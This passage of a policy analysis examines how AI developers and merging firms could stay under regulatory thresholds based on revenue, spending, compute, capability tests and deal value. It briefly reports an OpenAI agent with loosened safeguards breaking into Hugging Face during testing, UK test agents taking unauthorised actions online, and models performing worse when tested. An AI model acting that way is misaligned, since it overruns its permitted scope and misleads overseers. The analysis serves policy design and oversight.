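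Suppose a developer starts a year with annualized revenue of $200 million, which then doubles every six months. It earns about $433 million in its first year and $1.7 billion in its second. The state laws wouldn't treat it as large until January of the third year, when its annualized revenue would be $3.2 billion. If the law instead counted revenue over the past twelve months, recalculated on the first of every month, the developer would cross $500 million by 1 March of the second year, ten months sooner.

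A rolling window also makes timing tricks much less useful. A developer heading for $510 million in 2027 revenue could postpone $20 million of new business from December to January. Under a calendar-year test, its 2027 revenue would be $490 million, and it would stay out of the large tier for all of 2028. With a rolling window retested monthly, the postponed business would be back in the total on 1 February, so the developer would gain only one month. To stay out longer, it would have to keep postponing business, in increasing amounts if it was growing.

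Congress's drafters moved in this direction. The June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), tested revenue over the preceding calendar year, as the state laws do. The July bill replaced this with the 36-month window and the monthly retest.

A window that long keeps a developer covered after it cuts its spending. If a lab spends $50 million a month for two years and then stops, it remains above the $1 billion threshold for another seventeen months. This suits a safety law, because the models the lab trained with the money will probably still be in use.

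Ball and Ramakrishnan address the delay by counting planned spending. If a lab began spending $100 million a month in July 2026, their test would cover it on 1 January 2027, because it would plan to spend $1.2 billion that year. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the lab would meet the spending threshold on 1 May 2027, after ten months of spending totaled $1 billion. A test based only on the previous calendar year's spending would not cover the lab until January 2028.

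Under a planning test, it is hard to prove what a lab planned to spend, because it can budget $990 million and then overspend. But a lab that size will have signed contracts for chips and shown forecasts to investors, so a regulator with the power to demand documents could check the budget against those records.

### Gross and net revenue

In September 2026 several news outlets reported OpenAI's annualized revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, as $70 billion. A month later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The figures differed because they treated sales through partners differently.

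Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the companies.

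Whether a developer reports gross or net revenue depends on whether it is the principal in the sale or only an agent. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says this depends on who controls the client relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Two companies with the same business model can reach different answers, partly because their contracts differ.

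A developer could therefore lower its reported revenue by rewriting a contract. If a cloud partner takes over the customer relationship and responsibility for the service, the developer may be able to record only what the partner passes on. This would be a clear case of structural evasion, because the same customers would still pay the same price for the same model.

The amounts are large enough to matter near a threshold. OpenAI's lower figure is five-sevenths of the higher one. At that ratio, a developer whose customers paid $700 million would record $500 million, which isn't "in excess of" the state line. The effect varies a lot between companies. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching methods would cut its revenue by only 6 to 10 percent. With a cut of that size, a developer's customers could pay up to $532 million to $556 million before it crossed the line.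 OpenAI and Anthropic are both far above $500 million, so it is middle-sized labs that could use the difference to stay under the line.

The state laws use the phrase "annual gross revenues", but the amended New York text doesn't define it, and neither does the July FRONTIER text. When a partner sells access to a developer's models, a regulator could argue that "gross" covers everything customers paid, while the developer could reply that the partner's share never belonged to it. Legislators could settle the point by counting whatever end customers pay for access to a developer's models, no matter who collects the money.

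Outsiders can learn little from press reports about where a developer stands against a revenue trigger, because a growing company's annualized revenue runs well ahead of its actual revenue. *万亿估值背后的"数字口径游戏"* (Dong, 2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, gives Anthropic's actual revenue for 2025 as about $4.6 billion, at a time when its published annualized figure was above $9 billion. At the same ratio, a lab that announced $900 million in annualized revenue in December could truthfully report earning less than $500 million that year.

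### Which spending counts

Spending tests also have accounting problems, most clearly with chips. If a lab buys $1.5 billion of chips and spreads the cost over five years in its accounts, as companies commonly do with equipment, it records $300 million a year. After three years it has recorded $900 million, which is below the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

The bill's July text from the U.S. House of Representatives addresses this by counting amounts "paid or incurred", whether the company books them as an immediate expense or spreads them out. The whole $1.5 billion would count when the lab paid it. The lab could still avoid that single payment by renting the chips for $25 million a month, which comes to $900 million over 36 months.

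The bill covers spending on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. It doesn't list running a model for customers, so a lab that uses the same chips for training and for customers has to divide the cost. If the shared cost is $1.2 billion, attributing a fifth of it to customers would reduce the counted spending to $960 million. A regulator would need usage records to tell whether that split was fair or chosen to lower the total.

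New York's original Act avoided part of this difficulty. According to *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, it priced compute at the published market rate for cloud computing, as reasonably assessed by the developer, regardless of what the developer had actually paid. The total would have been the same whether the developer owned the chips, rented them or got a discount from a cloud company that was also an investor.

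But market prices change. The 90-day run of about 10^26 operations in the earlier example takes 56 million chip-hours, which cost $100 million at $1.78 an hour. As the hourly rate drops, larger and larger training runs fall below a fixed dollar threshold. The measure also leaves out salaries and data, which the FRONTIER Act's definition can include.

### The case for revenue tests

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, wants legislators to base regulatory thresholds on revenue. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue on the firm's behalf that a company with large sales has shown it can pay for lawyers and auditors, whereas a company with large training costs may have shown only that investors believe in it. Start-ups raise hundreds of millions of dollars because they must spend heavily on training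 to compete, so a threshold of $100 million in training costs would put them in the same category as the largest technology companies.

They also say that nobody can reliably work out what a model cost when several companies have each paid for part of its training. Their example is a model DeepSeek made by training Meta's open Llama model on the reasoning of a stronger DeepSeek model. They estimate that its final training run probably cost less than $1,000, while all the related research at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. They also estimate that as much as 90 percent of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run.

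This is a good argument against measuring the cost of a single model, but a much weaker one against Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to measure everything a company spends on AI in a year. The company's total includes its failed experiments and leaves out what Meta spent, and nobody has to assign each dollar to a model. The complaint about start-ups also weakens as the spending threshold rises, because a company that can spend $1 billion a year on research can afford the staff to write a safety framework.

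The objection that risk doesn't depend on sales is harder for them to answer, and the revenue thresholds they mention strengthen it. They say a Texas proposal with a $100 billion revenue threshold would probably still separate start-ups from larger companies. But it would also have exempted Anthropic, which had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, and OpenAI, which according to Dong expects about $35 billion for the whole of 2026, so it would be of little use in a law on frontier AI.

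### The case for regulating by research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan start from the idea that danger comes from a company's conduct as well as the models it trains. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A group of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. Rules that apply to models above a certain size would not cover any of these risks.

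They compare AI developers to banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it ships, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank can make a safe product risky overnight through a failure in its own processes, so regulators supervise the bank itself. They think AI developers are closer to banks, since a widely used AI system faces new attacks all the time and needs constant monitoring.

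They prefer to identify these companies by research spending. A high threshold exempts small firms, and legislators can follow changes in company budgets more easily than changes in training methods. A rule that covers the company also avoids arguments over when an updated model counts as a new one. The developer could instead report regularly on whatever it was training and running. They stress that the $1 billion figure is only an example, and that a law could also combine spending with a compute test.

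They expect developers to try splitting their research budgets between several companies, but argue that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Courts sometimes hold owners responsible for what their companies do, labour law can treat connected firms as a single employer, and bank regulators check for common control. They also expect any attempt to be obvious, since only a few companies are at the frontier. This argument is fair for a lab that sets up subsidiaries, but less convincing for two companies with separate owners that share the work by contract, because most of these doctrines depend on common ownership or control.

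The objection they find more worrying is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They reply that the leading developers will still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. For other companies, they suggest a separate regime if the number of firms is manageable, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but they admit they have no very good answer. If Birch spent $300 million to build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a $1 billion spending threshold would miss it. Lowering the threshold to $300 million would catch Birch, but also companies that spend as much and build nothing dangerous.

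## Capability triggers: testing what the model can do

A capability trigger covers a developer whose model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. It could therefore cover Birch without covering every company that spends as much.

Capability triggers are the hardest to escape by changing corporate form, because a model's test results don't depend on who owns it. If a company moves its lab into a new firm that earns only licence fees, the developer's revenue falls, but the model's abilities stay the same. If two companies each do part of the training, regulators can test the finished model without deciding whose compute or revenue to count. Testing also captures abilities that a model gained from training on an undisclosed model's outputs, or from better algorithms that needed less compute.

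A company could still evade a capability trigger by selling a model on its own while a separate partner sells the software tools that make it good at hacking. A test of the model alone would miss this, so testers have to try it with the tools that customers are likely to add.

### What a capability test costs

Someone has to choose which abilities to test. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission decided it couldn't precisely list the abilities that make a model general-purpose, so it used compute instead, while admitting that this was an imperfect proxy. Listing dangerous abilities is a smaller job, but a short list leaves gaps. The US government's new benchmarks cover only hacking, so they would miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but expert in virology.

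Capability triggers are harder to time than compute triggers. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but a capability test needs a trained model. By then, staff may already be using the model, and it may already be a target for theft. The test also has to fit between the end of training and the release, when the developer is in a hurry.

Testers must then draw out the model's full ability. A commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who simply asks will mostly measure the safeguards. According to the US standards agency NIST (2026), developers therefore often give its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), models with safeguards reduced or removed.

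Testing models without safeguards is risky. According to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), an OpenAI agent broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI had loosened the model's safeguards to see how well it could exploit software flaws in a supposedly isolated environment. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

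### Designation and rebuttal in the EU

The EU's compute threshold stands in for a capability test. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with tools such as benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also decide that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to this standard, whatever its compute.

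Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52* page). With the notification, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. According to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the provider bears the burden of proof and may have to notify before training ends. A provider that notifies this early must therefore base its arguments on predictions of the finished model's abilities.

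Maldonado points out that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, rather than by a fixed figure. This keeps the definition current but makes rebuttal easier for a developer that waits. A model that would have matched the best of 2025 may be far behind today's best, yet still as useful to an attacker as it would have been then.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the data set and the training compute. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, adds the number of business and private users and the model's autonomy. Several of these criteria don't measure what the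 model can do, and a company could influence some of them, for example by dividing its users among several distributors. But the Commission weighs them together, so a developer has no single number to stay under.

A designated provider can ask for reassessment after six months, but only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. Moving the model to another company would be a weak reason, because the Commission would be assessing whether the model still presents systemic risk.

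Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to check what providers tell it. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers matter most for rebuttals, where the provider has a strong incentive to choose tests that its model does badly on.

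### The classified American benchmarks

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses a capability test as its only trigger. Several agencies must develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The order doesn't mention compute, revenue or ownership.

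Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval.

The threshold is also classified, and the government shares it with developers only "as appropriate", according to The Next Web. Secrecy makes evasion harder, since a developer can't aim just below a threshold it doesn't know. But developers may ask whether a model under development qualifies, and one that asked about several successive versions could work out roughly where the threshold is.

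Secrecy also causes problems for developers that aren't trying to evade anything. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that they may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public has no chance to comment on the criteria. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objects that a developer can't opt out of the label even though the rest of the scheme is voluntary (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, while the agencies make the final decision.

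The public knows little about how the scheme has worked since August. On 3 August the White House said the voluntary framework was finished but did not say what was in it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to it, and its source said only a handful were in the room. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that he named no participating companies and that his remarks didn't establish that the programme was fully operational. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in October the Federation of American Scientists found no public definition of a covered model.

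Developers can avoid the scheme most simply by declining to take part, which *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) identified in July as one of its gaps. In late June the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI and Google had done (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

A developer can also avoid the test by releasing its model's weights. In early August the White House told major developers that the scheme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Few leading labs would give away their main product to avoid a 30-day test, but some companies publish weights for business reasons. A developer can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. The exclusion gives up the main advantage of a capability test, because whether the scheme covers a model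 now depends on how its owner distributes it as well as on what it can do.

The government has put more visible pressure on developers outside the scheme. In June, before the framework existed, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The administration also restricted Anthropic's Mythos models, and ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. A company that skips the tests may still face such pressure, but only if officials already know what it has built.

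### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

The state laws use capability thresholds at a later stage, inside the safety frameworks that large developers must publish. Each developer sets its own thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It can therefore lighten its obligations without changing its corporate structure, by wording the thresholds so that few models meet them or by choosing undemanding tests.

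Some developers do apply their thresholds when it is to their disadvantage. OpenAI's framework has a "critical" level for models that may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at that level, and the company had already slowed the model's release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). However, ARI says that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety commitments, or found ways around them, in the past two years.

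Maldonado wants Congress to direct CAISI to write a capability-based definition with industry and update it regularly. This would stop each developer from choosing its own test. But outsiders would need to see results to judge whether the definition worked, and in June Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

### Effort, versions and internal use

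The result of a test depends heavily on how hard the tester tries. Suppose each attempt by a model to break into a test network has an independent 2 percent chance of success. With 35 attempts per network, the model breaks into just over half of the networks, and with 100 it breaks into about 87 percent. If the law covers models that can break into half the networks, a developer that stops at 30 attempts per network can truthfully report that its model falls short, even though an attacker may be willing to pay for 100.

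The rule therefore has to specify the number of attempts, the computing budget and the tools, and an outside tester should be able to repeat the tests. The earlier estimates of how far heavy inference can substitute for training suggest how much capability testers could miss with a small computing budget. A model may also perform worse under test than in ordinary use.

Developers now release the same model in several versions. OpenAI made Astra widely available but at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that in November the company launched a version of Astra for vulnerability research. Restricting access is a sensible precaution, and OpenAI had already given Astra its highest cyber rating. But if a law tested each product separately, a developer could submit the restricted version and cite its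 low score while keeping the more capable model on the same servers. Testing the underlying model with its safeguards off, and applying the result to every version, prevents this.

Models that never leave the company are harder to cover. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission's approach to hidden teacher models may not cover a model that a lab keeps only for its own research, including research on building the next one. In the American scheme, the 30-day access period comes before release to trusted partners, so a model that no partner receives has no release date to count back from. Lawmakers could instead require the test within a set time after training ends, or before staff begin to use the model widely.

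### A cheap filter, then a test

Serious testing takes specialists, computing time and sometimes a secure site, so a regulator can't test every model. It needs an easy way to choose which ones to test, and compute is the measure usually proposed.

Suppose developers release 300 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and the regulator can test 30. If it picks them at random, it will find one dangerous model on average. If a compute filter picks out 30 models that include eight of the dangerous ones, a good test will find all eight. But if three of those eight developers rearrange their training to stay under the filter, the regulator will find only five, and a better test won't help because the other three are never tested. A two-stage trigger, which filters models and then tests them, is therefore only as hard to evade as its filter, unless the regulator has another way to reach the models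 below it.

The EU has two ways to cover models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. The first is the duty to notify, which applies to any model with high-impact capabilities. A developer that kept its count at 9 × 10^24 and then found that its model matched the best would still have to tell the Commission. But a developer can avoid finding out by not testing. The second is designation by the Commission, which resembles the power of some competition authorities to review deals below their thresholds. Designation works best for released models, since researchers and customers can try them and report concerns. For a model in internal use, the Commission would probably depend on a leak or a whistleblower.

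Lawmakers can also make the filter harder to evade by setting it lower. A low threshold is much less of a burden if crossing it triggers only a test rather than the full set of duties. Kumar and Manning's median projection implies about 37 new models a year above 10^25 operations until the end of 2028. A well-staffed agency could probably test that many.

A filter at that level would also defeat most splitting between companies. Each of the two companies in the earlier example would be far above 10^25, and they would have to divide their combined 1.4 × 10^26 operations among at least fourteen companies to stay under the filter. Distillation is a bigger problem. If it cuts training compute tenfold, a student model could match one trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and still fall below the filter. It would then be tested only if it were designated or its developer gave notification.

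## Turnover thresholds in merger control and the deals they missed

Like an AI regulator that can test only a few models, competition authorities need a simple way to pick out the takeovers worth examining. Most use turnover, a company's annual sales. This test can miss takeovers of companies that become important before they sell much.

### How merger notification works

In the EU, companies whose deal meets the thresholds must notify the European Commission and wait for approval before they complete it. The Commission has 25 working days to clear the deal or open an in-depth investigation, which usually lasts up to 90 more. It can approve the deal, approve it on conditions (such as the sale of part of the business) or prohibit it. According to the Commission's *Evaluation of procedural and jurisdictional aspects of EU merger control* (2021), the Commission had examined about 8,000 cases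 since 1990 and opened in-depth investigations in fewer than 4 percent.

Companies work out for themselves whether they have to notify a merger, just as AI developers work out for themselves whether the American state laws cover them. Authorities like turnover partly because a company can read the figure off its last audited accounts before it signs a deal. *Setting Notification Thresholds for Merger Review* (2008), from the International Competition Network, a body through which competition authorities coordinate, says a good threshold should cover only deals with a real link to the country reviewing them and should use something countable, such as sales or assets. Sales inside the country meet both conditions.

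Clear numerical thresholds also let authorities screen out harmless deals and companies avoid needless filings. Brazil, for example, replaced a subjective threshold with one based on both parties' gross revenue (Askin, 2013, *Merger Review Convergence and Implementation*). The OECD (2016) found that turnover and assets were arguably the most common notification tests, though a fair number of countries also used deal value or market share.

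### The EU test

The Commission reviews a deal that passes either of these tests:

| | Main test | Alternative test |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover of all the companies combined | Over €5 billion | Over €2.5 billion |
| EU turnover of each of at least two companies | Over €250 million | Over €100 million |
| Turnover in each of at least three member states | No requirement | Over €100 million combined, and over €25 million for each of at least two companies |

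The one exception is that a deal stays with a member state if each company makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover there. The thresholds haven't changed since 1998.

Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that the companies counted in a takeover are the buyer and the target. A deal therefore meets the thresholds only if the target has substantial sales of its own. If a company with €80 billion in turnover buys a start-up with €20 million, their combined turnover is far above €5 billion, but the deal meets neither test because the start-up is below even the lower threshold of €100 million. Two paper makers with turnover of €3 billion each worldwide and €300 million each in the EU would have to notify their merger even if they sold different kinds of paper.

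Without the rule, a multinational would need the Commission's approval to buy a local bakery. But the rule treats a bakery and a promising technology company alike if their sales are the same. Tzanaki's *Dynamism and Politics in EU Merger Control* calls the thresholds "an almost impermeable barrier" to advance review of deals for small targets, and says the US has no such gap.

### Facebook and WhatsApp

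The usual example is Facebook's purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp. Facebook (2014) announced the deal on 19 February 2014 at a price of $19 billion, made up of $4 billion in cash, $12 billion in shares and $3 billion in stock for WhatsApp's founders and staff. WhatsApp had more than 450 million monthly users. Most of the price was a set number of shares, so the total rose with Facebook's share price and had reached $21.9 billion by October, according to Institutional Investor's *Deals of the Year 2014* (2014).

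WhatsApp had revenue of $10.2 million in 2013, less than three US cents per user, and lost $138.1 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Facebook's WhatsApp returns US$10m in sales*. Facebook paid more than 2,000 times that revenue for the company. Even if WhatsApp had earned all its revenue in the EU, it would have reached only about 3 percent of the €250 million threshold. Because WhatsApp was a private company, the public couldn't check this until its accounts came out with Facebook's *Form 8-K/A* (2014) on 28 October, three weeks after the deal closed.

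Facebook was in no hurry to raise WhatsApp's sales. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that products become interesting as businesses only when about a billion people use them, TIME reported. That is a commercial reason for low revenue, unrelated to merger control.

Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp reached the Commission because some EU countries use tests other than turnover. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Fines Facebook US$122 Million for Providing Inaccurate Information*, the deal met national market-share tests. Bird & Bird's *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts* explains that three national authorities would have reviewed it, so Facebook chose to refer it to the Commission for a single review. Turkey had no market-share test. In 2021, while examining WhatsApp's new data-sharing terms, the Turkish Competition Authority noted that the companies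 never had to notify the deal there because it was below the turnover thresholds.

The European Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp without conditions on 3 October 2014, five weeks after notification. It reasoned that WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger weren't close competitors, that many people used both, and that users could easily switch to other apps. It also found that plenty of data useful to advertisers would remain outside Facebook's control (*Commission approves acquisition of WhatsApp by Facebook*, 2014).

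During the review, Facebook told the Commission that it couldn't reliably match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts automatically. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission then found that automatic matching had been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), the approval stood because the Commission had also assessed the deal on the assumption that matching was possible. Facebook said that its errors "were not intentional".

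WhatsApp has since become important enough that in June 2026 the European Commission (2026) ordered Meta, Facebook's parent company, to keep it open to rival AI assistants during an investigation. This importance could not be predicted from WhatsApp's 2013 revenue, but its price and number of users did suggest it. The case doesn't show that a better trigger would have changed the result, because the Commission reviewed and approved the deal anyway. A different threshold also wouldn't have prevented the misleading answers, which are a problem of false reporting.

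### How many deals went unreviewed

The US Federal Trade Commission studied 616 purchases, each worth at least $1 million, that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made between 2010 and 2019 without reporting them to the merger authorities. The count excludes patent purchases and hiring deals. Among targets whose age the commission knew, at least 39 percent were less than five years old. The American reporting test is based mainly on deal value, so this is not a count of deals that escaped a turnover test, but it does show that large firms buy many young companies without any review.

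The Commission's 2021 evaluation has the best count of deals that the EU's turnover test missed. Its staff started with more than 3,500 deals from 2015 to 2019 worth over €1 billion each. The Commission had reviewed only 10 to 13 percent of deals that size, but many of the others had no link to Europe. The staff then looked closely at 744 deals, mainly those in digital industries and pharmaceuticals and those priced at more than five times the target's sales.

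| Deals among the 744 | Digital | Pharmaceutical and biotech | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a link to Europe and a cross-border dimension | 91 | 52 | 48 | 191 |
| Might also have merited EU review | 42 | 24 | 21 | 87 |

Those 87 deals average about 17 a year, when companies were notifying roughly 350 a year to the Commission. The staff had only public information, and they could count a deal as possibly meriting review just because the two companies' businesses overlapped or were connected in some non-trivial way. They chose the 744 deals for their industries and high prices, so the 12 percent rate doesn't apply to takeovers in general.

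The count leaves out smaller deals, which make up most of the largest technology companies' acquisitions. The evaluation cites a French estimate that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft made 634 acquisitions between 1991 and 2018. The Commission found only six acquisitions worth more than €1 billion from 2015 to 2019. It lists Facebook's 2020 purchase of Giphy, a library of animated images, among the smaller deals that might have deserved a review.

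In pharmaceuticals, the worry is that a company will buy a rival's unfinished drug, which has no sales yet, in order to abandon it. The evaluation cites a study by Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, who called such deals "killer acquisitions" and estimated that there were 46 to 63 a year, at least 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their mostly American sample.

The Commission's own cases are more direct evidence that a product without sales can matter to competition. In several mergers, including Johnson & Johnson's purchase of the drug company Actelion in 2017, it looked at products still in development and cleared the deal only after the companies offered remedies. It could review these mergers only because the companies' sales of other products passed the thresholds. If an independent start-up had owned the same project, the Commission probably could not have reviewed its purchase.

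### The case that most of these deals were harmless

In the Commission's public consultation of 2016 and 2017, 61 of 98 respondents saw no significant gap in the rules. Companies and their lawyers have an interest in saying so, but of the fifteen national competition authorities that replied, seven agreed with them and only three saw a gap. A panel of special advisers reported in 2019 that the thresholds didn't need to change yet.

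Fairly good evidence supports their view. National authorities reviewed, or appeared able to review, about half of the 191 deals with a European link, and none required remedies under national rules in the EU. Only one seems to have raised concerns elsewhere. Many of the American deals were also small. About 65 percent of the FTC's 616 were worth between $1 million and $25 million, and more than half of those with staff figures involved targets with no more than ten full-time employees outside sales.

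But the deals that national laws covered may differ from those nobody reviewed, and the harm from a killer acquisition is hard to see because the lost product never appears. Slaughter (2021) made the related point in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter Regarding Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions* that the FTC doesn't always know about all the deals it should.

Since the early 2000s, the Commission has found competition problems in about 5 to 8 percent of notified mergers each year. If the same share applied to the 87 possible candidates for review, roughly four to seven would have been harmful over five years. That is a small number, but one of them could be as important as WhatsApp.

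### Counting the whole corporate group

EU law counts the turnover of a company's whole group, including its parent and the parent's other subsidiaries, but leaves out sales between members of the group. According to Chambers, it uses net sales from the most recent year with audited accounts. One of the national chapters in the Chambers guide lists the links that typically put two companies in the same group: owning more than half of the capital, holding more than half of the votes, having the power to appoint more than half of the board, or having the right to manage the business.

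This stops a large buyer from keeping its own turnover out of the test by making the purchase through a new subsidiary with no sales, which would cost only as much as registering a firm.

Companies still argue about which group members count separately. HeidelbergCement and Schwenk, two German cement makers, used a joint company called DDC to buy cement businesses in Croatia and Hungary. The Commission counted each owner's turnover separately. The buyers argued before the EU General Court that the Commission should have attributed their turnover to DDC instead. Only one company in the deal would then have been above the individual threshold, and the Commission would have had no power to review it, although the same owners would have been buying the same plants.

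Counting the whole group's turnover doesn't help catch deals for small, independent targets, because they have no group to add. When a company sells one of its divisions, only the division's turnover counts as the target's, so a research unit with no sales counts as zero even if the seller is huge.

The affiliate rules in the state AI laws work the same way. They cover a frontier lab with almost no sales of its own if it belongs to a large company, but not if it is independent, like Alder.

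### What follows for AI revenue triggers

None of these studies shows a company holding down its sales to avoid merger review. The targets had low turnover mostly because they were young, were still developing a product, or put gaining users ahead of income. A start-up hoping for a buyer usually has good reason to show rising sales. An anti-avoidance rule therefore won't cover AI labs that fall below revenue triggers only because they have nothing on sale yet.

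Merger history is weaker evidence about deliberate evasion, because the studies count deals that went unreviewed without looking at how companies kept their accounts. Merger control also uses turnover from a year that has already ended, so a company that decides in June to sell itself can't change the figure. But an AI developer faces the revenue test every year and can prepare for the next one.

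Companies do respond to merger thresholds in other ways. The evaluation cites a study by Wollmann, who found that about 300 more mergers a year took place between direct competitors after the US raised its reporting thresholds in 2000. Those companies didn't need to disguise their mergers because they no longer had to report them.

One of the main reasons merger control uses turnover is that local sales show a deal matters to the country reviewing it. That reason doesn't apply to the state AI laws, which count a developer's revenue toward the $500 million threshold wherever it was earned.

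Merger authorities deal with hundreds of takeovers a year, so missing a few may do little damage, but so few developers train frontier models that an AI law that misses one could leave out a large part of the risk. The WhatsApp deal reached the Commission because some countries used a different test. The three state laws lack that safeguard because they share one revenue threshold.

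## Deal-value thresholds and the evidence that firms price deals to stay under them

In 2017, three years after Facebook bought WhatsApp, Germany and Austria added a deal-price test for merger review alongside their turnover thresholds. The new test can cover a takeover if the buyer pays more than €400 million in Germany or €200 million in Austria.

### Why a high price isn't enough

The German and Austrian competition authorities explain the test in joint guidance, *Leitfaden Transaktionswert-Schwellen für die Anmeldepflicht von Zusammenschlussvorhaben* (Bundeswettbewerbsbehörde, 2022). When a buyer pays far more for a company than its sales justify, the authorities take this as a sign of an innovative idea with market potential. They want to review these takeovers in advance because a market leader can absorb a young rival, change its product or shut it down.

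The companies must also have a large combined worldwide turnover, and domestic turnover above €50 million in Germany or €15 million in Austria, according to Freshfields' *Revised guidance on the Austrian and German transaction value threshold*. A big buyer can usually meet these conditions alone. Finally, the target must have substantial operations in the country.

Lawmakers added this condition because a deal's price, unlike a company's sales by country, doesn't show where the company does business. As a column in Competition Policy International (2019) explains, they had to ensure that a target with almost no turnover had a real link to Germany without using turnover as the test.

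In January 2022, more than four years after the thresholds took effect, the authorities still had too few cases to define "substantial" numerically, and they called their guidance provisional.

### Valuing shares and later payments

The authorities value a deal by counting everything of value that the seller receives in connection with it, including cash, shares, property, licences and payment for agreeing not to compete. They normally add any interest-bearing debt that the buyer takes on, since a buyer that accepts €100 million of the target's debt will pay roughly €100 million less for its shares. They leave out fees for lawyers and bankers.

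For listed shares, the companies use the average price over the three months before notification, weighted by trading volume, so that one unusual day doesn't determine the value. If the shares aren't listed or rarely trade, the companies can use a valuation report based on any recognised method that values the business as a going concern. The authorities normally presume that the result is right if management confirms it.

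Buyers of young companies often promise to pay more if the company reaches a target, an arrangement called an earn-out. The companies have to estimate each later payment, multiply it by the chance that it falls due, and discount it to its value on the day the deal closes. In the guidance's example, a buyer owes €10 million in three years if Brazil approves a drug, which is 85 percent likely, and the discount rate is 10 percent:

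€10 million × 0.85 ÷ 1.10³ ≈ €6.39 million

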